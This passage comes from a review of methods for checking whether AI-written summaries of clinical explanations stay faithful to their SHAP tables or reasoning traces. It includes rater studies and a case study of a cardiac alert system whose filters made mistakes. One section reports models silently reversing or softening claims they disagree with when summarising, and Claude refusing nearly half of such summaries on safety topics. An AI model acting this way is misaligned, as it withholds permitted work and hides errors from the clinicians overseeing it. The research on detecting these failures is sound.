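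The same weights give each sentence a "groundedness" score, which is high when attention concentrates on one part of the source and low when it is spread thinly. With HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, the score was higher for a supported sentence than for an unsupported one 77% of the time. With the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, this figure was only 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing the wording of each sentence with the source did about as well for the medical model (76%) and better for the general one (70%). The main advantage of using attention is that the model has already computed it.

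Yan and colleagues suggest withholding the lowest-scoring sentences for a clinician to review. Withholding a fifth of the medical model's sentences raised the share of supported sentences among those left from 61.7% to 72.6%. The model wrote 3,000 sentences, of which 1,150 were at least partly unsupported. About 490 of the 600 withheld sentences would have been among these, but about 660 flawed sentences would have stayed in the summaries.

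A sentence can link to the right passage and still misstate it, for instance by turning "possible" into "definite". Of the medical model's sentences with exactly the right sources, only 63% were fully supported. All these figures are approximate because another AI model labeled both the sources and the errors, with a manual check of 100 sentences.

In the breathlessness summary, each bullet would link to a sentence in the trace, so a doctor could click it to read the surrounding argument. Software could also highlight the parts of the trace that no bullet links to. The highlighting would show that the summary omits the unknown kidney function, but in a long trace it would also mark a lot of harmless repetition.

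### Which checks catch which errors

The summary of the breathlessness case has omissions but no fabrications. Adding the invented swollen calf shows how each check handles both:

| Check | Three true bullets | With the swollen calf added |
|---|---|---|
| Claim support | 3 of 3 supported | 3 of 4 supported, calf flagged |
| Coverage | 3 of 6 points kept | 3 of 6 points kept |
| Sufficiency test | Passes | Passes, perhaps more easily |
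| Fact change | Shows whether each finding matters | The chart has no calf finding to change |
| Source links | Points 4 to 6 have no link | Calf has no good link |

Claim checking is the most direct test for fabrication, and measuring coverage is the most direct test for omission. Source links can help with both if someone follows them in both directions, from the bullets to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the bullets. A fact-change test exposes an omission only when the tester thinks to change a fact that the bullets don't mention. The sufficiency test is unreliable for either error, and an invented clue that fits the diagnosis can even improve the result. It is still useful for finding summaries too vague for anyone to work out the answer from.

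The two main checks can miss distortions. If a bullet read "heart failure excluded", a claim checker should flag it, but a careless coverage judge might see the words "heart failure" and count point 4 as kept. The coverage judge therefore has to compare the meaning of each point, including how certain it is.

Most of these checks use a language model as the judge, and Yuan and Zhang found that such judges rated summaries as more faithful than human raters did. The study's texts included news, dialogues and scientific papers but no clinical notes.

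### Summarisers that correct what they disagree with

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) found that when models summarise a document, they change claims they have read correctly but believe to be wrong. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models generally believe in one version and contradicted it in the other. Both versions presented the claim as the finding of a large study. The models only had to summarise what the document stated, and a summary that reported the claim accurately and added a separate disclaimer counted as faithful.

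Every model was less faithful to the version it disagreed with, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and was faithful to that version 67% of the time. There was almost no gap on subjective topics, where models have no firm belief, so reading ability is unlikely to be the cause. When the researchers asked for reasoning first, Claude often argued that the document was misinformation and then declined to report it.

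A reader would notice if a model refused to summarise a document, but might miss a reversed claim. On safety-related topics, Claude refused to summarise 47% of the documents it disagreed with. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim without comment in about the same share of cases. Before a training stage that teaches models which of two answers people prefer, it had done so in only 6%. When given 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models summarised 37% to 46% unfaithfully, but they nearly always softened the claim rather than reversing it.

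These documents weren't reasoning traces, but traces do contain medical mistakes. Suppose the breathlessness trace had falsely stated that contrast dye is safe whatever the patient's kidney function. A summariser that wrote "check kidney function before the scan" would give better advice than the original model, but it would also hide a dangerous error from the one person in a position to notice it. The models that explained SHAP tables did something similar when they changed a surprising sign back to the expected one. A claim checker should catch the correction, unless the checking model makes the same correction when it interprets the trace.

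Instructing models to be faithful only partly solves the problem. Across 15 overall comparisons, the instructions raised faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points, but five models got worse. Without the instruction, one of the five, Gemma-3 12B, had often reported the claim accurately and added a disclaimer. With the instruction, which barred it from adding its own judgement, its faithfulness fell by 26 points on some safety topics. A prompt for clinical summaries should therefore let the model report a doubtful step and flag its disagreement separately.

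Having the summariser reason more doesn't reliably help. Asking Llama-3.1-70B to reason first widened the gap from 26 to 41 points. Yuan and Zhang found that step-by-step prompting often produced summaries closer to a reference text but less grounded in the source.

Developers could test their own summarisers with the paired design from Zahraei and colleagues, planting a known medical error in half of a set of reasoning traces and counting how often the bullets report it.

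### Working from the summary

The most practical test of a summary is to have someone do a job with only the summary and see what goes wrong. Liao, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTEHR*, ran this kind of test with AI agents that search hospital databases. Each agent had to make decisions about a patient, such as the diagnosis, laboratory tests and prescriptions, after many rounds of queries. One existing method, ReSum, periodically replaces the long record of those rounds with a summary. The researchers' method, RetroSum, writes a summary from the whole record and keeps both.

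The results for Grok-4.1-fast, one of the strongest models in the study, show what the summary lost. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine how many of the agent's answers were right with how many of the right answers it found:

| | Full record only | Summary replaces record | Summary beside record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.384 | 0.382 | 0.427 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.186 | 0.088 | 0.186 |
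| Average of six tasks | 0.250 | 0.224 | 0.261 |

The summary barely affected the diagnosis, but the score for laboratory tests fell by more than half. This is similar to the breathlessness case, in which three bullets are enough to reach "pulmonary embolism" but not to see that two blood tests are missing. However, the laboratory score fell for only three of the five models and rose for the other two, though slightly for one of them.

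Liao and colleagues give two reasons for the losses. A result that looks irrelevant at first may become important only after a later result, when the summary has already dropped it. Summaries also tend to lose exact numbers and wording that the agent needs for its next step. Agents that worked from summaries alone often used up all 100 permitted turns, searching again for information they had already found.

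Smaller models scored higher when a summary replaced the full record. Qwen3-30B's average rose from 0.159 to 0.164 and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 0.180 to 0.199, probably because the length of the full record hurt their performance more than the loss of detail did. Clinicians who are short of time may also do better with a summary. For Qwen3-30B, giving the agent the full record alongside the ordinary summary raised the score from 0.164 to 0.188, and letting only the summariser look back over the full record raised it to 0.180. Both results support providing a short summary and keeping the full record available, although a doctor may never open the link to the record, whereas an agent reads all the text it receives.

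### What commercial providers show

Most of these checks need the trace, and the largest commercial providers no longer release it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation as of November 2026, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. The newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default. The documentation describes the summaries as preserving the key ideas of the reasoning, but gives no measurement to support this.

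Chen and colleagues' March survey listed Anthropic's API as a source of raw traces. That is no longer true, and it may not have been true of most models in March. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (January 2026) states that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

OpenAI's approach is similar. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, as of June 2026, developers receive a summary of the reasoning only if they request one, and some must verify their organisation first. The API reports how many tokens the model used for reasoning, so a developer can tell that a two-line summary condenses thousands of words but can't read them. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries.

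Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in an August comparison that the reasoning itself was more detailed than the summaries that providers display.

Outsiders can't check whether a provider's summary matches the hidden reasoning trace. OpenAI and Anthropic return or offer an encrypted copy of the trace so that the model can continue a conversation, but developers can't read it. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse, and developers couldn't confirm that the repeated version was accurate. Without access to the trace, Wu and colleagues could not calculate Reasoning Recall for OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model in their study. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which covers 22 human rights cases, does not score the available summaries because they were often empty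 and possibly unfaithful.

A developer who compares bullets with a provider's summary can also get a misleadingly good result. Suppose the provider's summary of the breathlessness trace keeps four of the six points, and the hospital's bullets keep three of those four. The bullets then cover 75% of the summary but 50% of the trace, and only the provider could calculate the second figure.

A hospital without access to the model's reasoning can still run two of the tests, because they need only the bullets and the model's answers. It can run a sufficiency test, or it can change a fact in the chart and rerun the model. Neither test compares the bullets with the reasoning, so the summary in the breathlessness case would pass the sufficiency test and would fail the other only if someone thought to add the missing results.

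The remaining option is for the hospital to run a model itself. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce a reasoning trace that the hospital can keep. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how developers can pass on the full reasoning of its open model, which is not available from its hosted models. Attention-based links also require a model of this kind, because they use the numbers inside the network. The model may be less capable, however, and the hospital would then have to weigh a better-documented explanation against a diagnosis that is more often wrong.

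## Clinicians and AI judges as raters

Many developers have people grade the summaries, either in place of automated checks or to test whether those checks are right. The errors graders can find depend on what they compare the summary with. A cardiologist who sees only three bullets can judge whether they make medical sense, but needs the source explanation to judge whether they match it.

### Errors in summaries of patient notes

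The most careful rating studies examine a related task, summarising a patient's record with a language model. In the strictest of these, raters check one statement at a time against the record and classify each error by type and possible harm.

For poisoned patients, *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward round records from two language models with those from physicians. Judging by its statistical tests, the comparison rests on 768 sets of scores. These are the mean numbers of errors per record:

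| | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| All errors | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

The models omitted more than twice as much as the physicians but fabricated no more. Omissions made up 63% of the models' errors, so a study that counted only fabrications would have found the models as good as the physicians.

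*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a 290-bed Japanese hospital, found the opposite pattern, with 19 hallucinations and one omission. Ten of the hallucinations were major, meaning they affected diagnosis or management. Outright fabrications were the most dangerous type, with five of six rated major. The omission, which concerned the other illnesses of a patient with cerebrovascular disease, was also major.

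Part of the difference may come from what raters count as an omission. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines an omission as missing information that was in the reference text and necessary for safe and effective care. Raters can easily disagree about what is necessary. The researchers did not estimate how common errors were, because they found errors too difficult to label reliably.

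Average harm can also hide serious errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 visits and found both hallucinations and omissions in the summaries from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but a hospital also needs to know how many were dangerous.

These rates probably don't carry over to summaries of explanations. Abandoned ideas in traces and medically surprising signs in SHAP tables make them hard to summarise accurately, and patient records contain few of either. A discharge summary also has a section for each major topic, whereas three bullets have to leave out most of the source, so raters first need to agree on which omissions matter.

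These studies' methods are more useful here than the rates they report. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, for example, a doctor graded AI-written consultation notes while listening to the recordings and referring to the transcripts. The number of errors varied considerably between products, and none produced perfect summaries. Like that doctor, someone grading a summary of an explanation needs access to the original.

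### Two students and 100 SHAP narratives

In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) gave their raters that access. Their risk model predicts whether a patient with a mental health condition will return to the emergency department within 30 days. A language model then explains the prediction in prose, using the SHAP values, the patient's characteristics, averages for the whole patient group and the thresholds for low and high risk.

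A medical student and a graduate student in clinical informatics independently checked 100 randomly chosen narratives. Both had the patient records, the SHAP rankings and the group averages. They looked for factual errors, medically implausible statements, contradictions within the text, and factors with the wrong rank or direction. They found one error, a figure of 92 that should have been 93, and rated it minor.

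This is the best human evidence so far that a language model can turn SHAP values into accurate prose. With one error in 100, the true error rate could still be about 5%. The raters had no separate score for omissions, so a narrative that correctly described the factors raising a patient's risk but left out a large one lowering it could have passed on all four counts.

The students agreed perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 1.0. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

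kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here kappa depended on a single narrative. If one student had missed the incorrect number in it, the two would still have agreed on 99 of 100 narratives, but kappa would have been 0, because raters who pass 99% and 100% of narratives would agree 99% of the time by chance. With so few errors, kappa is little evidence of how well the students could spot them.

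A narrative that matches the table can still mislead. Several of the most influential inputs were categories such as "unclear/other" for exercise or home environment, which mostly meant that nobody had recorded the information. The statement that an unclear home environment raises the risk would be accurate, but a clinician might take it for a fact about the patient's housing. Ahmed and colleagues warn about this and recommend that explanations distinguish patient characteristics from gaps in the records.

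Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, also checked every narrative by hand against the original numbers, but they don't report how many errors they found. This check would miss a problem in the source explanation itself. They estimated each input's contribution by shuffling that input alone and measuring the change in the prediction. Unlike true SHAP values, these contributions need not add up to the right total. They can also understate inputs that overlap, such as the several inputs here that came from the same two pain scores.

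### Twelve cardiologists and a question about trust

Many evaluations ask clinicians what they think of an explanation instead of having them check it. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, surveyed 12 practising cardiologists about a system that detects abnormal heartbeats from a wearable monitor. A language model turns the system's prediction and the top SHAP values into a short report. The cardiologists saw reports on normal and abnormal beats similar to the paper's two examples, which show the heart tracing and a SHAP chart beside the text.

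| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The explanation of a normal beat is plausible | 11 of 12 |
| The explanation of an abnormal beat is clear | 10 of 12 |
| The report increases trust | 11 of 12 |
| The report provides new clinical insights | 7 of 12 |
| I would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid | 9 of 12 |

The survey had only 12 participants, so the 95% confidence interval for the trust question is wide, from 61.5% to 99.8%. A larger survey would narrow that range but would not measure fidelity, because none of the five statements is about whether the text matches the SHAP values. Khalid and colleagues describe the survey as formative feedback and say it measured perceived clarity, trust and usefulness rather than any effect on diagnosis.

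One of the paper's examples shows how a plausible report can go beyond its source. The model labelled a beat "anomaly" with 92% confidence, mainly because of a wide QRS complex (the main spike on the tracing) and an inverted T wave. The report called these strong indicators of a premature ventricular contraction, an extra beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. That diagnosis was in neither the label nor the SHAP values, so the language model appears to have added it, even though it was instructed not to give unsupported diagnoses. Most cardiologists would probably agree with the report's statement, so a cardiologist rating plausibility would pass it, but one rating fidelity should at least question it.

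More trust is useful only if the prediction deserves it. A survey that included some wrong predictions could have tested whether the reports made the cardiologists trust those too. (Experiments that measure clinicians' decisions come later.)

### Two physicians and 12 pairs of reasoning summaries

In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated condensed reasoning from a diagnostic system. In this system, several copies of a language model, each prompted as a different specialist, discuss a case and test how the diagnosis changes when they alter a finding. The system then condenses their reasoning into one final trace.

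Two licensed physicians compared 12 of these condensed traces with ordinary step-by-step traces for the same cases. They saw the case, the correct diagnosis, both predicted diagnoses and the two traces side by side, without knowing which method had produced each trace. They trusted the condensed trace more in 67% of judgements and the ordinary one in 17%. They found the ordinary traces wordy and repetitive, with more factual and logical errors.

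The physicians agreed much more about some kinds of error than others. For the condensed traces, their 24 judgements (12 each) were:

| Question | Answered yes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cite findings that are not in the case? | 4 of 24 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Does it contain incorrect medical information? | 9 of 24 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Does it identify the key findings, risk factors and diagnoses? | 19 of 24 | 58% | −0.15 |
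| Does it contain a critical failure? | 2 of 24 | 83% | 0.00 |

Both physicians flagged the same two traces for invented findings, but they agreed less about completeness. The published figures imply that one physician rated 11 of the 12 traces complete and the other rated eight complete, and that they never rated the same trace incomplete. The figures also imply that one physician found two critical failures, such as ruling out a life-threatening emergency without cause, while the other found none.

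Twelve pairs are too few for precise estimates, but the difference makes sense, because a rater can confirm a fabrication by searching the case for one finding but has to decide what should have been there to identify an omission. One reviewer's judgment that a summary is complete is therefore weak evidence. Readers may also trust shorter text more even when it is no more complete. When the physicians marked specific flaws, they recorded four failures to consider something necessary in the condensed traces and three in the ordinary ones.

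The physicians could check the traces against the case, but they could not judge how well the final trace reflected the specialists' discussion because the rating screens did not include it. With one of the two models in the study, the specialists still disagreed when the discussion ended in 23% to 36% of cases, depending on the data set. A final trace that left out this disagreement would have looked tidier, and the physicians could not have detected the omission.

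### An AI grader in intensive care

Clinicians' time is expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model as the grader. Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, for a system that predicts deaths in intensive care. GPT-4o turned the prediction model's output into a report that interpreted the risk factors, recommended examinations, treatment and follow-up, and ended with a short summary.

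For each of 120 admissions, GPT-4o wrote nine reports, one for every combination of three prompts and three sets of inputs, or 1,080 in all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded them on 25 items, for a total of up to 100 points. The items covered qualities such as precision, applicability and comprehensiveness. The mean scores were:

| Prompt | Patient data only | With predicted risk | With risk and SHAP values |
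|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Detailed, over five turns | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Adding the risk and the SHAP values raised the score with every prompt, but by only 1.2 to 5.3 points. Switching from the simple prompt to the five-turn one added 20 points even without the risk or the SHAP values. Yeh and colleagues suggest that SHAP values add little when a patient's measurements are clearly extreme, and might help more when they are borderline.

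The table also shows that this score can't test fidelity, which it wasn't meant to do. A writer that wasn't given the SHAP values can match them only by guessing, yet its five-turn reports scored 88.6, compared with 89.8 for reports based on the real values. The paper describes the graders applying the 25 items to the reports, but doesn't mention them comparing the text with the SHAP table.

Such a score would also put short summaries at a disadvantage. In a second test, eight models wrote reports on 360 other admissions. Among the five that did not reason before answering, the ranking by score matched the ranking by length exactly, from Llama 4 (about 1,500 tokens and 78.0 points) to GPT-4o (about 3,200 tokens and 90.4 points). The longer reports may well have been better, but an item scores zero when its content is absent, so three accurate bullets would probably score badly.

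To find out whether Claude graded as clinicians would, Yeh and colleagues used a separate set of 90 reports on 30 admissions. Six clinicians (intensive care doctors, residents and nurses) graded them in panels of three. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between reports rather than disagreement between graders:

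| Graders compared | ICC |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.836 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the clinicians' average | 0.979 |
| o3-mini with the clinicians' average | 0.975 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with o3-mini | 0.971 |

Claude appears to agree with the clinicians more than they agree with one another, partly because averaging removes individual quirks. Each AI grader scored every report three times, and the researchers compared the mean of those scores with the mean score from a panel of clinicians.

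The mix of reports also makes high agreement easy to achieve. Each of the three prompts produced 30 of the 90 reports, and the prompts differ greatly in the quality of the work they produce. In the larger test, with all inputs available, the choice of prompt accounts for about 92% of the variation in Claude's scores. A grader that could only recognise which prompt produced a report, and gave it that prompt's average score, would correlate with Claude's scores at about 0.96. The high ICCs therefore show that Claude can tell a thin report from a thorough one, but not that it would notice one wrong sentence in a thorough report.

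### Shared blind spots

Two graders can also agree because they miss the same errors. In a hypothetical set of 100 SHAP summaries, 25 contain one error each. Five give a wrong laboratory value. In the other 20, the writer has changed the surprising sign of a SHAP value to the medically expected one. A clinician and an AI grader check all 100 summaries against the patient's chart, but without the SHAP table. Both notice the five wrong laboratory values, and both pass the 20 changed signs because those sentences make medical sense. They agree on every summary, so kappa is 1.0, even though they found only five of the 25 errors.

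Giving both graders the table should help the clinician but may not be enough for the AI grader. In the Explingo study, GPT-4o missed reversed directions even when given the table. A language model prone to writing "poor urine output" may also fail to flag the phrase when grading.

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that AI graders may agree partly because they share training data or biases. They chose a grader from a different company than most of the models whose writing it graded, which reduces the risk that it will favour its own style. However, models from different companies still learn from much the same medical literature.

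The risk is greatest when no human grades the summaries. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, an AI evaluator compared both the clinicians' and the language model's summaries with the full chart, while clinicians only helped to design and validate the scoring rubric. Even with the chart, the evaluator could misread an entry in the same way as the summarising model. It would then mark the model's mistake as correct and could mark the clinician's correct version as an error.

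A developer can test graders by planting errors in accurate summaries and counting how many each grader finds. Some of the errors should be medically plausible, such as an unexpected clinical sign changed to the expected one, because even a poor grader would find obvious mistakes.

### A rating form for fidelity

A form for rating fidelity shows the source explanation and the summary side by side. For SHAP values, the source is the full table. For a reasoning trace, it is the whole trace with a numbered list of its important points. Someone writes this list before seeing the summary, because the summary may influence what the rater considers important.

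Take the patient with the high lactate, whose urine output was good and lowered the risk. Suppose the summary reads, "Lactate of 4.2, suggesting sepsis, age 78 and poor urine output raise this patient's risk." A completed form might look like this:

| Question | Rater's entry | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: which important items are missing? | Urea, oxygen saturation | Minor |
| Fabrication: which statements have no support in the source? | "Suggesting sepsis" | Severe |
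| Direction: which effects are reversed? | Urine output | Severe |

The severity scale can follow Ahmed and colleagues, who call an error minor if it has no clinical impact, moderate if it could cause misinterpretation, and severe if it could affect a clinical decision. Sepsis is rated severe here because it might lead a doctor to start antibiotics. For a reasoning trace, the form also needs a question about certainty, to catch summaries that change "possible" to "definite".

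It is better to ask raters about medical plausibility and fidelity in separate questions. If one score covers both, a plausible fabrication can gain as many points for plausibility as it loses for fidelity. It is also better to hide the correct diagnosis from raters until they finish rating, because a rater who knows the model was wrong may look harder for faults.

At least two people should complete the form independently, and the developer should publish each person's count for each type of error, as recorded before they discuss any differences. A single overall agreement figure could hide differences between error types like those in the study by You and colleagues, where the physicians agreed completely on invented findings and hardly at all on completeness. The raters also need to check enough summaries. If they find no severe errors in 100 summaries, the true rate could still be as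 high as about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 summaries with no severe errors.

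## A documented system and the errors its filters missed

Rating a finished summary can reveal an error but seldom shows which pipeline step caused it. MedROAD V3's developer, Boulanger (2026), describes the system's intermediate steps and their faults in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*. Every five minutes, the system estimates the risk that a patient in cardiac intensive care will deteriorate within 12 hours. Deterioration means starting a drug that supports the circulation, starting invasive ventilation, or dying in intensive care. When the risk crosses a threshold, a language model writes a three-sentence narrative for the patient's record.

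No hospital has used the system on patients. The test was retrospective, using records of 25,214 stays at one Boston hospital, and Boulanger used an invented patient to test the step that writes to the record.

### From 86 inputs to three sentences

The risk score draws on 86 inputs:

- 57 that mostly describe the patient, such as the average heart rate over five minutes, the latest lactate and the change in weight over three days
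- 21 flags, one for each vital sign or blood test, that record whether the measurement is missing
- 8 record-keeping inputs, such as the time since the last nursing entry and the time since admission to intensive care

The flags and the record-keeping inputs together are the "care-process" inputs. They reflect what staff did and wrote down rather than what they measured.

Three models score each five-minute window, and a small fourth model combines their scores with roughly equal weights. SHAP explains only one of the three, a decision-tree model called XGBoost, so the narrative reports the combined risk but gives reasons from XGBoost alone. The reasons also depend a little on chance, because the software calculates SHAP values against 100 randomly chosen windows. When Boulanger drew a different 100, an average of 4.65 of the top five inputs stayed the same, so about one comparison in three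 had a different input. The narrative names only the top two inputs, and nobody has measured how stable those are.

The software takes the five largest SHAP values, ignoring their signs, and puts them in a prompt under the heading "Top physiological drivers". It sends the prompt to Claude with instructions to write exactly three sentences. The first should give the risk score and its significance, the second should name the two most important physiological drivers, and the third should recommend the single most appropriate immediate action.

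The original design would have given Claude the vital signs, laboratory results and medication list, and instructed it to phrase its conclusions as possibilities. The version that Boulanger tested sent only a case reference, the risk score, the threshold and the five SHAP rows, with no instruction to hedge. The third sentence therefore has very little support, since SHAP values don't show which treatment to give.

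### Two filters and a fixed template

One filter checks the narrative's form. It requires three sentences, no mention of AI, and no demographic description of the patient. The other checks the numbers:

grounding score = numbers that match a value in the prompt ÷ all numbers in the narrative

A narrative must score at least 0.90 to pass. The published example is short and contains only two numbers, so a single unmatched number is enough to fail it.

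This makes the filter strict about numbers, but it doesn't check what they refer to. If the prompt gives lactate a SHAP value of +0.383, a narrative that reported "a lactate of 0.383" would presumably score 1.0. So would one that quoted every number correctly but recommended something dangerous. Boulanger acknowledges the second problem, and the software includes a test that demonstrates it so that nobody mistakes the score for a safety guarantee.

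If a narrative fails either filter, or Claude is unavailable, the software fills in a fixed template with the risk score and the two largest SHAP values. This fallback doesn't use a language model, so its text can't contain hallucinations.

### Seven rejections, all wrong

Boulanger sampled 180 alerts from patients the models had not seen in training. The alert threshold was a predicted risk of 2.3%, low enough to catch 90% of the windows that preceded a deterioration. At that threshold, about 8% of alerts come before a deterioration, so most of the narratives explained false alarms.

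The filters accepted 173 narratives and rejected seven. All seven rejections were mistakes:

- Four narratives mentioned the "white blood cell count", and the first filter read "white" as a description of the patient's race.
- Three said that the patient might deteriorate "within the next 12 h". The prompt didn't contain the number 12, so the second filter treated it as invented, and each narrative scored 0.67.

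The filter had made two similar mistakes earlier. It counted the alert threshold as a fabrication, although the prompt supplied it. It also took digits from the case reference, pt-c5ec64213962, and treated them as clinical values, which lowered an accurate narrative's score to 0.333.

Boulanger concludes that neither filter has been shown to detect errors. The 180 narratives may have contained no invented numbers for the number filter to catch. But no clinician reviewed the 173 accepted narratives, so the test can't show whether they contained few errors or the filters missed them. Changing a few numbers on purpose and running the number filter again would at least have shown whether it detects the one kind of error it was built for.

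### Record-keeping presented as physiology

The more serious errors were already in the prompt. In 42% of the alerts, the input with the largest SHAP value was a record-keeping input, usually the time since admission to intensive care (38% of alerts). In another 23%, it was a missing-measurement flag, usually for lactate (22% of alerts). In 21%, neither of the top two inputs was physiological. These shares come mostly from low-risk windows and might differ at a higher threshold.

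The software passed all of these inputs to Claude as "physiological drivers". It also removed the prefixes that marked their type, so "meta_icu_los", the length of the intensive care stay, became "icu los". Claude could probably work out the abbreviation, but the prompt still labeled the length of stay as physiological.

In 18% of alerts, the top two inputs were a blood test and the flag marking that same test as missing. One narrative would make little sense to a doctor because it listed a reduced lactate, which lowered the risk, beside "a pattern of missing lactate measurements, which raises concerns".

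The flags matter because the software fills in missing results. If there is no recent value, it uses the middle of a fixed range. For creatinine the range is 0 to 20 mg/dL, so a patient with no result enters the model with a creatinine of 10. The median in these records is 1.0, and a real value of 10 would mean severe kidney failure. The flag lets the model learn to discount the false value, but a narrative could still list creatinine as a driver when nobody had measured it.

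Another fault affected the three inputs that track changes in a blood test over time. The software labelled every change "rising", even when the result had fallen. For example, a fall in troponin, which leaks from damaged heart muscle, is usually good news, but the label "rising" suggests continuing damage. The number filter can't detect the mistake because "rising" is a word. An extraction check could miss it too, because the data behind the text had the wrong label.

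### The template's own mistake

The words "elevated" and "reduced" caused a similar problem. A reader would take "lactate (elevated)" to mean that the patient's lactate is high, but in this prompt it meant that lactate had raised the predicted risk.

Boulanger gives an example with a risk score of 0.843 and five SHAP values chosen by hand. Both Claude and the template produced a narrative from it:

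| Input, as the prompt listed it | SHAP value | Claude named it | Template named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic bp rate (reduced) | −0.412 | No | Yes |
| Lactate (elevated) | +0.383 | Yes | Yes |
| Heart rate mean (elevated) | +0.221 | Yes | No |
| BNP (elevated) | +0.164 | No | No |
| Obs count (reduced) | −0.071 | No | No |

The first row is the rate at which systolic blood pressure was changing. Its SHAP value is negative, so the blood pressure trend was reassuring. Claude left it out and named the two inputs that raised the risk score most. The template ranks inputs by the size of their SHAP values and ignores the sign, so it listed "systolic bp rate (reduced)" as a main driver of a high risk score. Most doctors would read that as falling blood pressure, which is an emergency in cardiac intensive care.

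Both filters pass the template's text because every number in it is correct. The template doesn't use a language model, so it can't fabricate content, but it can still mislead by selecting the wrong content to include. When a filter wrongly rejects a narrative, the system can therefore replace an accurate explanation with a misleading one.

In the credit-risk audit by Pratama and Tseng, the prompt was correct, but the language model reversed the signs. It also omitted the loan size, which mattered more than the factor it singled out. In MedROAD's example, the language model handled a confusing prompt well, but the code around it was faulty. A developer who audits only the language model would miss that kind of error.

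### Why 45% is not a fidelity score

Claude's narratives named the input with the largest SHAP value in 45% of cases, and both of the top two in 33%. Boulanger does not report the first figure as "45% fidelity", because the instructions asked for physiological drivers and the top inputs often weren't physiological. If length of stay ranked first, Claude could either call it physiological, which is false, or leave it out, which counts as a miss.

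The score therefore rewards the wrong behaviour. A writer that copied the top of every list would score 100%, even though it would mislabel a care-process input as physiology in about two-thirds of the alerts. A writer that followed the instructions perfectly would score at most about 35%, because the top input was neither a flag nor a record-keeping input in only that share of alerts. It would score even lower if it also left out inputs that lowered the risk, as Claude did with the blood pressure trend.

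Since 45% is more than 35%, at least a tenth of the narratives must have named a care-process input as a driver. The figures don't show how many of the other omissions were sensible rather than careless. Finding out would require correcting the labels and running the test again.

### How much the model could learn from staff behaviour

The SHAP rankings raised the question of how much the care-process inputs could predict on their own. Boulanger retrained the system on different sets of inputs and compared the versions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen window that precedes a deterioration higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

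| Inputs used | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86 | 0.815 |
| All except record-keeping | 78 | 0.815 |
| All except missing-measurement flags | 65 | 0.815 |
| All except both | 57 | 0.808 |
| Only record-keeping and flags | 29 | 0.767 |

The system achieved 85% of the full model's improvement over guessing (0.267 ÷ 0.315) without any vital signs or blood results. This is partly because staff behaviour reflects what they already suspect. Suppose a nurse is worried at 9:00 and sends blood for a lactate test, and a doctor starts a drug to raise the blood pressure at 11:00. A window at 9:05 can record that a lactate is available, which helps to predict the 11:00 event. The input comes before the outcome, so the evaluation is fair in that narrow sense, but the prediction partly reflects a concern that the staff already had.

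As with the referring doctor's "PE?", the score may reflect the staff's own suspicion. A narrative that cited only lactate and heart rate would seem to confirm the nurse's worry independently, when the nurse's own actions might have produced much of the score. The length of stay, however, isn't a sign of anyone's concern.

The retraining experiment alone doesn't prove that the full model depends on care-process inputs. The model retrained only on physiology reaches 0.808, and the loss of 0.007 is within the variation that retraining can cause, so the two groups of inputs carry much the same information. The evidence that the model relied on care-process inputs comes from the SHAP values, which describe only XGBoost. Sicker patients also get more tests for good reasons. The records don't show when staff first became worried, so Boulanger can't separate the severity of illness from the staff's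 recognition of it.

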